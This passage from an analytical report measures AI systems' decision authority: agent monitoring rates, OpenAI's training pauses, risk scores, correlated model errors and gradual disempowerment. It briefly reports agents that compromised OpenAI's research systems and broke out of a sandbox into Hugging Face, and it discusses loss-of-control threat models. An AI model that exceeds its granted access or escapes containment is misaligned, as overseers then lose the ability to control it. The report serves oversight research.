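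The same release contains a better measure of how much authority the agents have, though only for one month. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated monitoring analysed more than a billion of their decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed transcripts afterwards and sent about 50 cases a week to people. A billion decisions a month is roughly 226 million a week, so people received about one case for every 4.5 million decisions. Employees also supervise their own agents, but they can't have looked at more than a small part of this work. The ratio of cases to decisions would make a useful series if Anthropic published it every month.

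Claude's share of Anthropic's code is the most quoted figure, but it is the least informative about authority. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. But engineers direct and review Claude's work, so the figure doesn't measure who decides to use the code. *When AI builds itself* predicts that human review will become the bottleneck if people can't read code as fast as Claude produces it. The company would then be under pressure to merge code that nobody has read, and Claude's share of the code wouldn't show whether it had done so.

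Agents' research looks weaker in an outside test. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents six days, thousands of dollars of computing, and the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course.

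The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The result is also compatible with the companies' figures, which mostly concern tasks that a person has already defined. But the result is a good reason not to read "Claude leads 26 percent" as a claim about who runs the research.

### Authority that people have taken back

People also withdraw authority, sometimes abruptly. On 20 July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to its September report. On 7 August it confined Astra, a model it had not yet released, to more secure environments because early evidence suggested that Astra might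 have critical hacking abilities.

In the week after that restriction, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in this kind of training fell by another 59.2 percent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that the other models had been using about three times as much computing power as Astra, and that the total fell by only about 2 percent. OpenAI limited its most dangerous model, and researchers moved much of the work to others. Computing power isn't the same as authority, but the restriction seems to have reduced the authority given to the most dangerous model more than the total given to all models.

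The pauses also had only a brief effect on the total. By October, OpenAI's researchers were using far more agent time than before the July incident. They were also doing more safety work, which had grown 77 percent since January, measured in documented working weeks. The pauses are good evidence that a company can take authority back, but they give little reason to think the long-run trend has turned.

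Earlier withdrawals of authority each applied to one system. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, Boeing cut back what MCAS could do, and Australia ended Robodebt, all after serious public harm. Waymo kept expanding after Cruise stopped, so the share of taxi rides without a driver continued to grow. Less dramatic withdrawals rarely make the news. If a shop switches off its refund software because it pays too many bad claims, nobody outside the shop hears of it, so software probably loses authority more often than it appears to.

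Laws that require a human decision should be a firmer limit, because they still apply when software improves. Courts can also broaden them, as the SCHUFA judgment of 2023 did with the EU's rule against solely automated decisions. But these laws achieve little where reviewers approve decisions without checking them, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did. Governments also grant software authority, as Utah did with prescriptions. Nobody seems to have counted how many rules take authority away from software and how many grant it.

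### Fields without a usable series

Driverless taxis have the cleanest data over time of any field in this report, because a ride with nobody at the wheel is easy to define and count. Waymo's weekly rides rose from more than 400,000 in February 2026 to more than 500,000 in June. These are mostly the company's own figures, though California's regulators also collect ride counts.

Most other fields have no comparable data. Official estimates of algorithmic trading use different definitions in different years. Even with a consistent definition, they wouldn't show whether software's authority has grown. Brokers have had to limit automated orders since the SEC's rule took effect, so software may handle more trades than in 2010 while a typical program can lose less money. Insurance claims and content moderation have only single measurements, with no earlier figures that use the same definitions.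 Armies publish almost nothing about how often software selects a target.

The last column of the table shows only the direction in which software's authority is changing in each field, because the size of the change is uncertain in almost all of them.

| Domain | Best series | Direction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in the US | Waymo's weekly rides | Up | High |
| Tools available to AI agents | Action tools' share of downloads, and total downloads | Up | High for the tools, medium for authority |
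| Coding agents | Claude Code's permission rules, to June 2026 | Up | High for Claude Code, medium for other products |
| Research at AI companies | Agent working time at OpenAI; share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic | Up, with a dip at OpenAI in July and August 2026 | Medium, since both companies measured themselves |
| Payments by AI agents | Monthly x402 volume | Down from November 2025 to May 2026 | Low, since it covers one protocol |
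| Medicine | None, only individual approvals | Probably up | Low |
| Financial trading | None with a constant definition | Unknown | None |
| Insurance, lending and public benefits | None, only single readings | Unknown | None |
| Content moderation in the EU | One reading of 43 percent fully automated | Unknown | None |
| Weapons | None | Unknown | None |

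## Whether the measures can be combined, and whether they track catastrophic risk

The series in the previous section have different units, such as taxi rides, tool downloads and dollars, so they can't be added together. Some people still need a single number. For example, a safety agency with ten inspectors has to decide whether to send them to a trading firm or a drone operator, and an insurer has to charge both a premium in dollars.

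Insurers already carry much of this risk without charging for it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes most cover for AI agents as "silent", because it comes from general cyber and liability policies that insurers priced without agents in mind. In a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, nearly half of the underwriters believed their customers managed AI risk adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported mature governance of autonomous agents.

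### Putting lives and money on one scale

The usual way to compare deaths with dollars is the value of a statistical life, which economists base on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death. That is the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), for analyses that use 2025 as their base year. The expected loss from a system is then:

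expected loss = probability of failure × (money lost + deaths × $14.2 million)

One hypothetical system is a trading program that can lose $500 million before a limit stops it, and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a fault that loses the full amount. Another is a company's fleet of delivery drones, which has a 1-in-10 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. No single drone accident can kill more than one person.

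| | Trading program | Delivery drones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure per year | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected loss per year | $500,000 | $1.42 million |
| Worst case from one failure | $500 million | $14.2 million |

The drones' expected loss is nearly three times the trading program's, but the program's worst-case loss is 35 times the drones'.

Whether the drones or the trading program ranks higher depends on whether the agency looks at expected loss or worst case, and hardly at all on the dollar value placed on a life. The drones have the higher expected loss at any value above $5 million per life, and the department's figure has been above $9 million since 2012. The trading program has the larger worst case at any value below $500 million. Critics of such comparisons usually attack the value placed on a life. For example, a notice in the Federal Register (2026) records a dispute over a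 proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission to double the figure for children. One economist saw "no sound rationale" for that approach.

An insurer that covers thousands of unrelated systems can base its premiums on expected loss, because losses average out across its customers. The trading firm has only one such program. If the firm has $400 million of capital, the fault would bankrupt it, however small the expected loss. But worst-case loss doesn't depend on probability, so it would stay the same even if the firm made the fault ten times rarer.

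Expected loss has the opposite weakness, because it depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. By the rule used for the robotaxis, the firm would need about 3,000 years of trading without such a fault to show with 95 percent confidence that the annual chance of one is below 0.1 percent. If the true chance were 0.3 percent, the program's expected loss would be $1.5 million, slightly more than the drones'.

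The formula also assumes that a disaster ten times as large does ten times the damage. Trout and colleagues suggest that a catastrophe causing about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of terrorism insurance halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

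### Scores that multiply ranks

Organisations that don't know the probabilities often assign points instead. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes such a score for AI agents at financial institutions. Impact runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that can trade or grant credit without human confirmation. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. Each tool adds between 0.5 points, for reading internal data, and 5 points, for irreversible acts such as wire transfers, up to a cap of 20.

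score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool points

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go into the top tier, and those below 15.2 go into the bottom one. A hypothetical agent that executes trades scores 35.2, while one that indexes documents with 60 read-only tools scores only 9.2 because of the cap. The paper also shows that tools alone can't lift an agent out of the bottom tier, but they can move an agent near the boundary into the middle tier. For example, five read-only tools raise the score of an agent with impact 8 and autonomy 3 from 14.4 to 15.4.

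Multiplying impact by autonomy is harder to defend. An agent with impact 10 and autonomy 2 scores 20, the same as one with impact 4 and autonomy 5. If impact 10 meant a possible loss of $1 billion and impact 4 meant $100,000, few people would call those risks equal. The points on such scales give only an order. The five autonomy levels could be relabeled 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would keep their order and fit their definitions equally well. The second agent would then score 64, while the first would still score 20.

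The score also counts human approval twice. If a bank makes a clerk approve every trade, the agent's autonomy falls from 5 to 1. Its impact also falls, perhaps from 10 to 5, because the top of the impact scale requires that nobody confirms the action. The score, which is the product of the two, falls 90 percent, from 50 to 5. But if the clerk catches harmful trades as often as Claude Code's testers caught dangerous commands, the harm falls by 13.6 percent.

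Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their framework on a simulated inventory of 17 agents, so there is no evidence yet that agents with high scores lose more money. But a bank with 400 agents can't study them all closely, and a rough score is a reasonable way to choose where to start. Under the proposal, top-tier agents need at least 500 sample runs to establish a baseline of normal reasoning, and bottom-tier agents need 50. Putting a few agents in the wrong tier would do little harm if staff could move them. A jump in one agent's score is also a good reason to check what changed. The bank should still keep the separate ratings, and because two agents that score 15 aren't equivalent to one that scores 30, it shouldn't add different agents' scores together.

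### One very powerful system

None of these numbers was designed to measure the risk of a society-wide catastrophe, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The term "loss of control" itself covers very different outcomes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reviews accounts that range from AI systems actively exercising power over people to AI merely playing the key role in determining humanity's future.

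The most intuitive measure is the peak, the most authority that any one system holds, because one program with authority to launch missiles could start a war, while a million programs that issue refunds can't. A government can also act on the peak, because few systems have that much authority and officials can examine each one. Trout and colleagues take a similar approach to insurance, proposing to cover the most extreme risks separately through arrangements such as a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees.

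But the peak counts only authority that somebody granted. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had permission to work inside a sandbox, so a register of the largest grants would have ranked them near the bottom. For systems that take authority without being granted it, it is more useful to know what they can do, how strong the barriers around them are, and how quickly someone can stop them.

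A system can also gain authority without breaking any barrier. According to *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a program that only gives advice gains real influence as its user loses the habit of questioning it. Suppose a finance director overrules 30 percent of a program's recommendations in January and 1 percent in December. The program has no formal authority in either month. Its advice may have improved, or the director may have stopped reading it. The only way to find out which is to plant errors in the advice and see whether the director catches them.

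A high peak is therefore better evidence of danger than a low peak is of safety. A system can do at least what its owner permits, so a very large grant is dangerous even if the system never exceeds it. A small grant does much less to show that a highly capable system is safe, because the system could exceed it.

### Many copies that fail together

A second view is that many small grants of authority can be as dangerous as one large grant if they all go to copies of the same model. For example, 1,000 companies might each run a copy of one agent, where each copy can lose $100,000 and has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year.

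| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $1 million | $1 million |
| Failures in a typical year | About 10 | None |
| Chance of losing more than $2 million | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail, losing $100 million | Practically zero | 1% |

The peak and the expected loss are the same in both columns. Even if nine-tenths of each copy's risk were independent, there would still be a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing the whole $100 million. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) raises this problem for a single institution. A bank willing to lose $10 million could approve each of these agents individually and still lose $100 million.

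Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for the cases in between. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's errors, ρ the average correlation between different agents' errors, and *N* the number of agents. Then:

variance of the average error = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. The researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. The variance of this part was 0.021 for a single model, of which 0.010 would remain however many models were added. By the formula, ten such agents would reduce the variance to about 0.011, and another 990 would barely reduce it further. If the errors were independent, 1,000 agents would reduce it to 0.00002.

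Buying models from different suppliers may not do much to reduce shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more alike as models become more capable, which makes it less reliable to use one model to check another.

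In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 across 568 questions. Some of this similarity would appear among people too, because a surprising event makes most forecasters wrong in the same direction. The correlations would be more informative if compared with those for human forecasters.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the rankings had been random and independent. Many of the applicants who got none may have been unsuited to the job, but one who was wrongly rejected would have had little to gain by applying elsewhere.

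Agreement between models can also be useful. In simulated markets, Ross and colleagues found that prices stayed closer to the true value as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. They then gave every model commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. When only language models were trading, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. This was a deliberately harsh test, since the commentary was unanimous and told the models to trade on the lower value.

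Agents that don't share a model can still fail together if one uses another's output. When the trade-execution agent failed in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, the framework blocked six others that depended on it, including a report formatter with a score of only 4.8.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that financial regulators' tools for systemic risk focus on human failure. It also claims that correlated behaviour by humans is always intentional, which is hard to reconcile with bank runs. Software may make correlated behaviour worse, but regulators have dealt with such behaviour before.

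There are good reasons to doubt that correlation alone leads to catastrophe. One repair can fix every copy, and the 1,000 agents in the example can't lose more than $100 million between them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), evidence of correlated failures in deployed agents remains limited. Stein describes the structural risks of agents as mostly theoretical so far. The robotaxis that stopped all over Wuhan appear to be a real but small case of correlated failure.

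The danger grows with the share of an activity that one system controls. If one company's software drove every car in the United States as safely as people do now, about 100 people a day would die on the roads. An update that made it ten times as dangerous would kill another 900 a day, or 6,300 in a week, although no single car had gained any decision authority. Trout and colleagues report that three providers already account for over 80 percent of deployments of the large AI models that agents run on.

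### Small grants that add up

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a very powerful system or a fault. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labour. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its workers educated and productive. If most of its revenue came from AI companies' profits, it would have less reason to do so, much as governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, a check that would disappear if software replaced them.

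Competition drives the process, because firms that insist on human decisions may lose business to firms that don't. The firms that profit can then use their money to influence laws, which makes the next step easier. This can happen even if each AI system does exactly what its owner asked.

For example, suppose 10,000 firms let software choose their suppliers for orders under $5,000. If each firm places 1,000 such orders a year, averaging $2,000, the software directs $20 billion of spending a year. Suppliers who depend on those orders will adapt their products and prices to the software's selection criteria. No single order matters much, there is no malfunction to stop, and a single firm that returned to human buyers would change almost nothing.

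On this view, the total is the number to watch. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI spends without supervision. The last resembles the measure of insurance payments that no employee handles.

But a large total doesn't necessarily mean that people have lost influence. For example, software approves trillions of dollars in card payments after cardholders have decided what to buy. A small total can be misleading too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. A decision by such a team would count as human even if the person had only passed on the assistant's answer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low influence from a permanent loss of influence, so researchers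 would also need to measure whether people could take authority back.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that this scenario includes only the feedback that makes things worse. People who lose jobs or influence tend to resist. For example, English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers demanded limits on AI. The United States, China and the European Union also regulate AI differently, so he expects their paths to diverge.

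Jedlička is right that people don't just watch. But Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes and cultural opposition to AI. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit a rule costs firms, the more they gain by evading it. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived.

The cases where people took authority back support him only partly. California, Boeing and Australia acted after deaths, injuries or unlawful debts, and Robodebt still ran for more than four years. A slow loss of influence might produce no victim who could sue.

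The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks, because Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that Norway still needs its citizens to work, and that they expect AI to remove that need.
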